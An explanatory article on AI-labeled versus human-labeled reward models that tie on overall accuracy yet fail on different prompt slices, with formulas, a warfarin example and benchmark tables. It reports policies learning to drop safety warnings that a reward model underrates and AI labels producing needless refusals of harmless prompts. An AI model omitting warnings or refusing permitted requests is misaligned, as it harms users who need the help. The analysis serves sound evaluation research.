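# Do AI-trained and human-trained reward models with equal overall accuracy fail on different prompts?

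## What does it mean for an AI-trained reward model to match a human-trained one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. Chatbot developers need this number because nobody can write down a rule for what makes one answer to an open question better than another. People can still choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the success of ChatGPT, developers collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust a language model until its answers score well. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as a proxy for the human judgement that developers care about.

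The comparisons no longer have to come from people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of AI feedback to 2022 work by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Lambert now counts it as a default method. Suppose two developers start from the same prompts and answers, but one pays people to compare the answers and the other has a language model do it. Both resulting reward models score 75% on the same test. They could still be wrong about quite different prompts, and some prompts matter much more than others.

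### From one comparison to a trained model

A user writes that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what to take for knee pain after a run. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The developers sample two answers from a language model. The first, the "fluent answer", is warm and well organized. It recommends taking ibuprofen with food, icing the knee, raising the leg, and seeing a doctor if the swelling lasts, but it leaves out the bleeding risk. The second, the "warning answer", is short and a bit clumsy, but it warns against combining ibuprofen with warfarin and sends the user to a pharmacist for an alternative.

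A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. A pharmacist would choose the answer with the warning. A hurried annotator with no medical training might well choose the fluent answer, which is harmful but looks acceptable to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. They then fit the scores to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

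$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The reward model's score is $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is all the adjustable numbers inside the model. The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than", so the left side is the probability that a judge picks $y_c$ over $y_r$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

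Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the fluent answer 1.2 and the warning answer 0.4. If the label favors the warning answer, the difference is −0.8, the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. The next training step raises the warning answer's score and lowers the fluent answer's. If the label favors the fluent answer, the same two scores give a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37, and the step widens the fluent answer's lead. The label alone determines which score rises, and the formula does not depend on who supplied the label or what the pair is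 about.

In the last stage, the developers train the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People don't check each answer. If the reward model scores fluent answers above answers that include warnings, the policy will tend to learn to leave warnings out.

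Before they get that far, developers normally check the reward model on preference pairs that they held back from training. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of those pairs on which the reward model scores the better answer higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Guessing gives 50%. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5, and the warfarin pair counts as much as any other. The formula also requires a reference label, which specifies which answer is $y_c$. In theoretical work this label comes from an ideal "ground truth" reward, but in practice it mostly comes from people, who can also miss the drug interaction.

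### How an AI labeler makes its labels

An AI labeler is a language model that supplies the preference label in place of a person. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The labeler receives instructions that describe the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt with the two answers, numbered 1 and 2, and finally a cue to name the better one. Often the researchers first have it write an explanation, which they add to the input before asking for the verdict. To get the verdict, they take the probabilities that the labeler assigns to "1" and to "2" as its next word and rescale them to sum to one.

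The order of the two answers affects which one the labeler prefers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the answers, their largest labeler still favored the same position 18% of the time, and their smallest did so 56% of the time. So they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. In the running example, the labeler might give the fluent answer 0.75 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, so the winner would depend on the order. The average is 0.60, which favors the fluent answer.

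That 0.60 is a soft label. A developer can round it to a hard label, under which the fluent answer simply wins, or train on it as it stands. With a soft label $q$ for the fluent answer, and $\Delta$ for that answer's score minus the other's, the loss on the pair becomes

$$-\big[\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. For $q = 0.60$ that means a lead of about 0.41. A hard label has no such resting point, since a bigger lead always lowers the loss. Soft labels therefore keep some of the labeler's doubt, and hard labels throw it away. Averaging over both orders removes much of the effect of position, but it does nothing about a leaning toward fluent prose, which is there in either order.

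The most obvious reason to use AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, at 2023 prices. Lambert's figures for 2026 are less than one cent for an AI label and a dollar or more for a human one, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. AI labeling is also faster, because a developer who changes the labeling instructions can relabel the whole dataset without recruiting and briefing anyone.

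Consistency is the third attraction, and the one that needs most care. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Suppose annotators notice a drug interaction 70% of the time and their slips are independent. Over a thousand similar pairs, 700 labels point the right way, and a reward model that fits them well will still score the warning answer higher. An AI labeler that overlooks the interaction in the same way each time supplies a thousand wrong labels, and buying more of them only makes matters worse. (It can go the other way: a labeler that always catches the interaction beats the annotators easily. A leading model of 2026 very probably knows about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the pair stands in here for less famous hazards.)

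Repeatability is weak evidence of quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun, with reliability above 0.95. But both were biased by the order of the answers: they chose the answer in a given position at a rate more than ten percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

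Many developers use both kinds of label. Zhong and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2022 work as using a language model to label harmlessness and people to label helpfulness. With that split, any weakness of the AI labeler affects the safety prompts. A more recent design uses a small set of human labels to guide a much larger set of AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 26 million preference pairs this way in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, they trained a reward model on AI labels, tested it on human-verified pairs, and looked for unlabeled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. The AI labelers then judged those new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples. If the reward model failed on the warfarin pair, the procedure would fetch up to eight pairs like it for labeling. The second stage used no human annotation.

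Such a model is a mixed-label reward model, and even its human labels are not purely human, since Liu and colleagues let their annotators consult search engines and language models as long as the final judgement was their own. Leading companies also still involve people in the process. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it still engages workers for preference selection.

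### Three different claims of parity

"AI feedback works as well as human feedback" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The most direct meaning is that the AI's labels agree with people's. Researchers run the AI labeler on pairs of responses that people have already labeled and count the matches, which doesn't involve a reward model. Raw counts somewhat overstate agreement, since random guessing would match half of the labels on a two-way choice. On RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, Norman and colleagues found that correcting for chance lowered the scores of their 21 judges by about ten points on average.

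Two reward models have aggregate parity when their pairwise accuracy over a whole test set is the same or nearly the same. Agreement between the AI and human labels doesn't determine this. A reward model trained on a large dataset can average out scattered errors in its labels, but it learns systematic errors as it would any other pattern. Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can therefore produce reward models of different accuracy.

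The most commercially important claim is that people like the two finished policies equally well. Evaluators see answers from both and pick the better one, and a win rate of 50% means a tie. In the Google experiments of Lee and colleagues, people liked the two summarization policies equally well even though the human-trained reward model was more accurate. Conversely, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found in a synthetic setting that reward models of similar accuracy could yield policies of quite different quality.

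In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved one reason for the mismatch. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of policy training depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny margins is perfectly accurate, yet it can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

A tie between policies is also weaker evidence of equal safety than it seems, because evaluators who overlook the bleeding risk will readily vote for the policy that omits the warning.

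### Slices, and the hypothesis

All three measures are averages, so each can also be computed separately on defined parts of the test set, called slices. The term is common in machine learning. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) gives a census example in which a model's overall error looked acceptable although the model was more accurate for women than for men. The slice gap is the human-trained reward model's accuracy on a slice minus the AI-trained model's, so it is positive when the human-trained model does better.

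Slicing by category means grouping the pairs by subject or type of harm. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scores reward models separately on six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and then averages the six scores. Two of the models tested, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4, both average 76.5, but INF-ORM scores higher on safety (96.4 against 89.5) and lower on factuality (74.1 against 82.7). The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the models differ in far more than the source of their labels (Claude Opus 4 is a general-purpose model acting as a judge). It does show that two models with the same average can differ by about seven points on safety.

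Test pairs can also be grouped by difficulty. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that the original RewardBench has separate tasks for Chat and Chat Hard. A pair can be hard because the two answers are close in quality or because telling them apart takes expert knowledge. The warfarin pair is hard for the second reason.

Slicing by annotator subgroup instead divides the labels, and the test pairs can stay the same. Accuracy is computed against only the labels from, say, pharmacists or annotators from one country. A reward model that favors the more fluent answer might match the general public's labels but not the pharmacists'.

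The hypothesis is that AI labelers do worst, compared with people, on safety-critical prompts, prompts that need expert knowledge, subtly harmful answers, and the preferences of some groups, and that overall accuracy does not reveal this. A developer who saw only that the two reward models had equal overall accuracy would have no warning of these weaknesses.

The first part of the hypothesis, that AI labelers do worse than people on some slices, has some support because an AI labeler's quality clearly varies with the material. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5 matched human preferences 84.1% and 84.6% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a model can tell which answer is objectively correct, they scored 66.4% and 86.4%. But these results compare one AI with another, not AI with people. If human annotators miss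 a drug interaction as often as the AI labeler does, the slice is hard for both and there is no gap to hide. The second part, that equal overall accuracy hides the gap, can fail separately. If the weak slices make up a large share of the test set and nothing elsewhere offsets them, the AI-trained model's overall accuracy also falls, and the developer sees the problem.

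## How can equal overall accuracy hide large gaps on some prompts?

Poor accuracy on one type of prompt lowers overall accuracy only in proportion to that type's share of the test set. Prompts with subtly harmful answers will usually be a small share, since most questions people ask chatbots are routine. A reward model can therefore do very badly on them and still match another model's overall accuracy by doing slightly better on routine prompts.

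### Overall accuracy as a weighted sum

Sort the test pairs so that each one falls into exactly one slice. (The warfarin pair needs expert knowledge and also contains a subtly harmful answer, but it has to go in one slice or the other, or the sum will count it twice.) If slice $s$ holds a share $w_s$ of the pairs, and a reward model gets a fraction $a_s$ of them right, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_s w_s\,a_s$$

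Two reward models that take the same test face the same shares. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$A^{\text{human}} - A^{\text{AI}} = \sum_s w_s\,g_s, \qquad g_s = a_s^{\text{human}} - a_s^{\text{AI}}$$

where $g_s$ is the slice gap. Aggregate parity means that this sum is close to zero. That happens if all the gaps are close to zero, but it also happens if large gaps in one direction cancel against gaps in the other once the shares have been applied.

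Here is an invented test of 10,000 pairs in which they cancel exactly:

| Slice | Pairs | Human-trained model right | AI-trained model right | Slice gap (points) | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,200 | 6,900 (75%) | 6,992 (76%) | −1.0 | −0.92 |
| Expert | 500 | 360 (72%) | 330 (66%) | +6.0 | +0.30 |
| Subtly harmful | 300 | 222 (74%) | 160 (53.3%) | +20.7 | +0.62 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,482 (74.8%) | 7,482 (74.8%) | 0.0 | 0.00 |

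The AI-trained model gets 30 fewer expert pairs and 62 fewer subtly harmful pairs right than the human-trained model, but it gets 92 more routine pairs right, so their totals are equal. On the 300 subtly harmful pairs, its performance is hard to distinguish from random guessing, which would often get 160 or more right. A developer who looks only at the overall accuracy in the bottom row would reasonably buy the cheaper AI labels.

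### How large a gap can hide

Rearranging the same sum for a single slice $k$ shows what an overall difference $\Delta$ permits there:

$$g_k = \frac{\Delta - \sum_{s \neq k} w_s\,g_s}{w_k}$$

If the two models are equally accurate on every other slice, the second term in the numerator is zero and $g_k = \Delta / w_k$. Developers often treat a one-point difference in overall accuracy as a tie, but on a slice that makes up 3% of the test, the gap can then reach 33 points. In the 10,000-pair test, one point is 100 pairs, and all 100 could be among the 300 subtly harmful ones. An AI-trained model would then score 41% on those pairs, which is worse than guessing, compared with the human-trained model's 74%.

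The limit on the gap falls quickly as the slice grows, from 20 points for a 5% slice to 4 points for a 25% slice. These limits assume that the two models are equally accurate on the rest of the test. If the AI-trained model is one point more accurate on the other 97% of pairs, the limit for a 3% slice nearly doubles, to about 66 points.

Gaps that large are unlikely. The formula is more useful for calculating how much a failure on one slice would lower overall accuracy. If the AI-trained model fell from 74% to pure guessing on the subtly harmful slice and matched the human-trained model everywhere else, its overall accuracy would drop by 0.7 points, and the two models would appear tied. If it got every pair in that slice wrong, the drop would be 2.2 points. A large test would detect that drop, but the overall figure alone would not show whether it came from this slice or from a slight decline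 on every kind of prompt.

A reward model can have a respectable average and still do worse than guessing on a whole subset of a benchmark. RM-Bench sorts its pairs of answers into three levels of difficulty, and in the Hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for one well-known reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which averaged 67.6% but scored 88.9% on Easy pairs and 42.1% on Hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The same paper reports changing the training of a smaller reward model to reduce its biases. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.6 on Easy ones, but the average changed by only 1.7, so an average can hide improvements as well as failures.

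### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two reward models can differ in accuracy on a subset of test prompts only if they pick different answers for some pairs in that subset. How often do equally accurate models disagree?

Each pair has two answers, so when the models prefer different ones and neither scores them as tied, exactly one model matches the reference label. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that only the human-trained model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the AI-trained model gets right. Pairs that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so equal accuracy means $b = c$, and the models disagree on $2b$ of the test. If both are 75% accurate, $b$ can be at most 25%, because the AI-trained model gets all of those pairs wrong. The models can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 50% of the pairs.

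If the errors are independent, the rate is $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, built a measure around this baseline. For two decision makers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, they compute how often both would be right or both wrong by chance, and compare it with how often that happened:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

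A $\kappa$ of 1 means identical errors and 0 means independent ones. Two models with 75% accuracy can disagree on at most half the pairs, which gives a $\kappa$ of −0.33. Geirhos and his co-authors applied the measure to object recognition and found that neural networks made strikingly similar errors to one another. But on two of the image types tested, line drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. This suggests that AI and human labels may also contain different errors, but a human-trained reward model is itself a neural network and may share many of its mistakes with an AI-trained one.

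Language models share some mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. Two reward models with 75% accuracy and that error correlation would disagree on about 30% of pairs, somewhat fewer than if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is larger between accurate models and between models that share a developer or an architecture. Reward models that differ only in their labels might well disagree on even fewer pairs.

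Would a low rate of disagreement be reassuring? It would have to be extremely low. At exact parity, the human-trained model wins half of the disputed pairs, and in the worst case all of those wins fall in one slice. If $D$ is the share of pairs on which the models disagree, the largest possible gap is

$$g_k \le \frac{D}{2 w_k}$$

Ruling out a 10-point gap on a 3% slice this way would require the models to disagree on 0.6% of pairs or fewer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule that even models differing only in their random training seed disagree about as often as they err, which here would be about 25% of the time. The gaps in the invented test above require disagreement on only 184 of the 10,000 pairs.

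A high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that there are gaps either, because two models could disagree on half the test and still be right equally often within every slice. The gaps depend on where each model is right when they disagree, and disagreement can be much more common in some groups than in others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found this in predictions of violent reoffending. Models with error rates within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. Choosing between those models on accuracy alone would be nearly arbitrary, and most of the consequences would fall on African-American defendants.

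### A real tie on RewardBench 2

The tie at 76.5 between INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 is a real case of gaps canceling out. RewardBench 2, the test they took, has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

- Factuality: spotting errors of fact, some of them slight and deep inside an answer.
- Precise instruction following: checking constraints such as avoiding a particular letter.
- Math: recognizing a correct solution.
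- Safety: preferring the right response to prompts connected with harmful uses, often a refusal.
- Focus: preferring an answer that stays on the question.
- Ties: treating equally good answers alike, such as different colors of the rainbow, while still ranking them above wrong ones.

In five domains, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to rank the correct one above all three. Guessing therefore yields 25%, rather than the 50% it would yield in pairwise comparisons. Ties has its own formula, which also accounts for the margins between scores.

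Malik and colleagues published these scores for the two systems in 2025:

| Domain | Prompts | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1 | 82.7 | −8.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 74.9 | −5.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4 | 89.5 | +6.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.3 | 86.2 | +4.1 |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2 | 83.7 | +2.5 |
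| Average of domains | | 76.5 | 76.5 | 0.0 |

INF-ORM's leads on safety, focus and ties add up to 13.5 points, and Claude's leads on factuality and math to 13.6.

To judge whether the two largest differences could be luck in the choice of prompts, we need their standard errors. Both systems answered the same prompts, so we use a paired calculation based on the prompts that only one of them got right. If $D$ is now the share of such prompts, $g$ the difference in accuracy and $N$ the number of prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{(D - g^2)/N}$. The published table doesn't give $D$, but the error rates limit its range. On safety, INF-ORM was wrong on 3.6% of prompts and Claude on 10.5%, so $D$ lies between 6.9% (if Claude also got wrong every prompt that INF-ORM did) and 14.1% (if they were never wrong on the same prompt). The standard error is then between 1.2 and 1.7 points. The same calculation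 for factuality gives 1.3 to 3.0 points.

Even at the unfavorable end of those ranges, the safety difference is about 4 standard errors and the factuality difference nearly 3. Both are larger than sampling error would plausibly produce, even allowing for their being the largest of six differences. The standard errors are probably smaller than this worst case, because different models tend to do poorly on the same questions (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own accuracy. By that rule of thumb, the standard error is about 2 points for factuality and a little over 1 for safety. The 5-point difference on math, which has only 183 prompts, is about 1.5 standard errors by the same rule and could easily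 be chance.

Safety filters can also distort a score. Malik and colleagues warn that those of commercial services may have interfered with some Safety prompts, so part of Claude's deficit there could come from blocked requests rather than poor judgement. The benchmark's Safety category mostly covers whether to help at all. One example prompt is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is to decline. The warfarin pair has more in common with Factuality, where INF-ORM is weaker, so INF-ORM's 96.4 on Safety is not evidence that it would catch a missing drug warning.

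This pair of systems illustrates the arithmetic but does not isolate the source of the labels, since INF-ORM isn't human-trained. INF, the company behind it, started from a cleaned version of a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original set, reports that people judged about 17% of its pairs, GPT-4 judged 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, judged the remaining 73%.

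Malik and colleagues' own training runs come closer to a controlled test. They trained reward models from the same starting model on either the Skywork pairs or the Tulu mix, which has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best Tulu-trained and Skywork-trained models had similar averages, 69.4 and 70.5 respectively. But the Tulu-trained model scored 12.9 points higher on factuality, 5.3 lower on safety and 16.1 lower on focus. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the averages were slightly closer (63.7 and 64.5), and the differences in these three domains were in the same directions.

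So training data can produce large, repeatable gaps on some prompts even when average accuracy is nearly equal. This comparison can't show whether Skywork's advantage on safety comes from its human labels. Some of those labels come from a safety dataset, but that dataset also supplied adversarial prompts, written to trick a model into complying. The two training sets also differ in prompts, answers and size, as well as in who did the labeling. A clean test would change only the labels.

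### Which average?

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, regardless of how many prompts each has, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. Averaging over prompts instead would give Focus 27% of the weight and Ties 5%.

The choice can reverse a ranking. By domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 79.5 to 78.4. Weight the same domain scores by their numbers of prompts and the Skywork model wins, 84.4 to 80.4. Gemini's advantages are in math, precise instruction following and ties, which together have 445 prompts, while the Skywork model is ahead in the three big domains. (INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 stay tied either way, at 81.3 and 81.1 by prompt.)

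Equal weights do make small slices more visible. When the three slices of the invented test count equally, the human-trained model scores 73.7 and the AI-trained one scores 65.1, so their tie depended on weighting the slices by size. Neither average is the correct one, though. Weighting by prompt estimates how often a reward model errs on a mix of questions like the test's, which is useful if that mix resembles real use and all errors are about equally serious. Weighting by domain assumes that each domain matters equally, which is a judgement readers may not share. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a leaderboard where users set their own priorities and see how the models then compare.

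Reweighting only helps with slices that somebody has defined. If subtly harmful answers made up 3% of the Safety domain, they would count for half a percent of the RewardBench 2 average, and even the Safety score would barely change if accuracy on them collapsed. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where high overall accuracy can hide the fact that a model keeps missing a rare cancer.

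An equal-weight average can also hide a steep drop in a large, clearly labeled domain. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-14B, a language model already trained to judge answers, and trained it further on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Its RewardBench 2 average barely changed, from 67.06 to 67.35, because gains in all five other domains offset a fall in its Safety score from 81.09 to 57.29. A smaller version of the judge lost 31 points on Safety, while its average fell by 1.65 points.

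The human votes may not be the main cause of the drop, because a more standard way of training on the same comparisons lowered the larger judge's Safety score by only about 6 points. Still, the drop occurred during training on human preferences, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis about AI labels. The new errors were concentrated on prompts where the correct answer was a refusal.

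## What have direct comparisons of AI and human preference labels found, category by category?

In 2023, Google researchers ran a comparison that changed only the labeler. Most later experiments also changed something else, which often had a larger effect than the labeler did.

### The 2023 comparison on three tasks

Lee and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, trained separate reward models for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly. The summarization pairs came from OpenAI (92,000 comparisons) and the conversations from Anthropic (more than 40,000 training pairs per task), and all of them already had human labels. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model of the time, labeled the same pairs again. So the prompts and answers were the same for both kinds of label. The team measured each reward model's accuracy against human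 labels on held-out pairs:

| Task | Human-trained | AI-trained | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 8.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 2.4 |

The AI-trained reward model was less accurate than the human-trained one on all three tasks, so a developer who averaged the scores would have noticed the difference. The gap was smallest on harmlessness, the safety task, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Each conversation task had about 2,000 test pairs, so the standard error of each gap is roughly one point, and the difference between the 8.2-point gap on helpfulness and the 2.4-point gap on harmlessness is unlikely to be chance. About two thirds of that difference is because the human-trained model did worse on harmlessness than on helpfulness, and the rest is because the AI-trained model did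 slightly better.

The test favored the human-trained models because their training labels and the test labels came from the same annotators. The summarization comparison was also flawed, because the AI-trained model started from a checkpoint already trained on Reddit summaries and the human-trained model did not. This mismatch made little difference. When both models started from the same checkpoint, the gap between them was 6.3 points with one checkpoint and 4.5 points with the other.

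Comparing the policies trained with these reward models gave quite different results. People chose the AI-feedback policy's summaries over the human-feedback policy's 50% of the time, and its helpful dialogue 52% of the time, neither distinguishable from a tie. For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each reply separately because many replies were equally safe and hard to rank. They marked 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the model both started from. After adjusting for reply length, the difference between the two policies was about the same, at 91% to 78%.

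So the less accurate reward model produced the safer policy. One possible reason is that many pairs contain two equally safe replies. Human labels on those pairs would be close to random, so failing to predict them would lower the reward model's accuracy without making the policy worse. But a policy that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100%, and the evaluators didn't rate whether replies to these prompts were useful, so some of the extra twelve points could come from needless refusals.

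Policies that tie overall can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read through the summaries and found cases where the human-feedback policy made up a plausible detail, such as the age of the post's author, and the AI-feedback policy did not. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote clumsier sentences. Follow-up blind ratings of accuracy, coverage and coherence on 70 examples showed no significant difference, but a sample that small would reveal only a large one.

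Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of asking the same AI labeler about summaries. A short instruction that did little more than ask which summary was better produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% of the time. A detailed instruction that defined good summaries and asked for reasoning first raised agreement to 78.0%. But the reward model trained on the short instruction's labels was more accurate, at 77.9% compared with 74.2% for the detailed one. People nevertheless preferred the policy from the detailed instruction 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. A developer choosing between the two reward models by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that led to the policy people liked less. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, and they warn against generalizing from it.

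The 77.9% model also came closest in the study to matching the human-trained model's overall accuracy, trailing it by 1.4 points. The team reported no breakdown of the model's errors by type of post or mistake, so nobody knows whether the two models failed on the same summaries.

Lee and colleagues trained a summarization reward model on a full set of human labels combined with AI labels. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone, and evaluators had no significant preference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues suggested that a much larger number of AI labels might do better, but they didn't try it.

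### New labels for the same safety pairs

Lee and colleagues used one score for harmlessness. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) split safety into five kinds of prompt and found that AI labels helped on some and hurt on others.

The team took pairs from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Lee and colleagues had also used, and replaced only the preference labels. GPT-4 had written 400 safety rules, which the team cut to 100 with as little overlap as possible. For each pair, a small language model picked five rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers probably differed most. Llama 3 70B then scored both answers against those rules, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels. They did this with 1,000,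 2,000 and 5,000 pairs, and ran each version with two random selections of data.

The test was the safety part of the original RewardBench. In four of its subsets, the better answer is a refusal. In the fifth, XSTest Should Respond, the better answer is helpful because the prompts only sound dangerous, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. A negative gap in the table means the AI-trained model did better.

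| Subset | Prompts | Human-trained, 5,000 pairs | AI-trained, 5,000 pairs | Gap at 1,000 | Gap at 2,000 | Gap at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 136 | 72.8 | 90.1 | −9.6 | −11.2 | −17.3 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | 93.0 | 98.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | 96.8 | 96.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
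| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | 94.0 | 89.6 | +4.2 | +5.0 | +4.4 |
| All | 740 | 91.2 | 93.7 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

With 2,000 training pairs, the AI-trained and human-trained models were one point apart in overall accuracy, which many developers would call a tie. But the AI-trained model was right on about 15 more of the 136 Do Not Answer prompts than the human-trained model, and wrong on about 12 more of the 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This is the best real example so far of the cancellation described in the previous section, because both models learned from the same pairs.

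The gap on Do Not Answer at 5,000 pairs is at least 3 standard errors by the paired calculation used earlier for RewardBench 2. The loss on Should Respond is less certain, at between 1.7 and 3.4 standard errors. It recurs at all three training sizes, but the test prompts are the same each time, so this is weaker confirmation than it would be with new prompts.

The direction of the gaps doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The AI labels did as well as the human ones or better on prompts that call for a refusal. Their weakness was needless refusal. This is a real failure, since a chatbot that won't discuss medication can't help someone on warfarin, but people usually worry about other failures when they replace human labels. Like the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, the test also provides little evidence about subtly harmful answers.

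The AI labeler and the people answered different questions, which limits how much of this result can be attributed to using AI. The AI scored every pair on safety alone, while HH-RLHF includes many pairs on which people chose the more helpful answer. People told to apply the same safety rules might also have produced a reward model that refused too much.

The models' starting point also matters. The main model in the paper began as an existing Skywork reward model with a safety score of 92.7. The HH-RLHF models very probably did too, since a thousand pairs would be unlikely to take an untrained model above 92. Most of what these models learned therefore came from older labels. Training the Skywork model on 5,000 human labels apparently lowered its accuracy on both kinds of prompt, from 77.2 to 72.8 on Do Not Answer and from 96.4 to 94.0 on Should Respond.

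### Which AI, and which people?

The same paper also compares different kinds of AI labels. Li, Gao and colleagues labeled another 1,000 pairs in several ways and trained a reward model on each version. When GPT-4 simply picked the better answer, the reward model scored 79.4 on Do Not Answer and 96.0 on Should Respond. When the labels were based on five rules chosen by the small model, it scored 91.2 and 93.2. When GPT-4 chose the five rules instead, the Do Not Answer score fell to 75.7. Do Not Answer scores therefore differed by more than 15 points depending on how the AI labels were produced, about as much as the largest gap between human and AI labels in the HH-RLHF experiment. Yet the three models' overall safety scores were all between 92.8 and 95.1.

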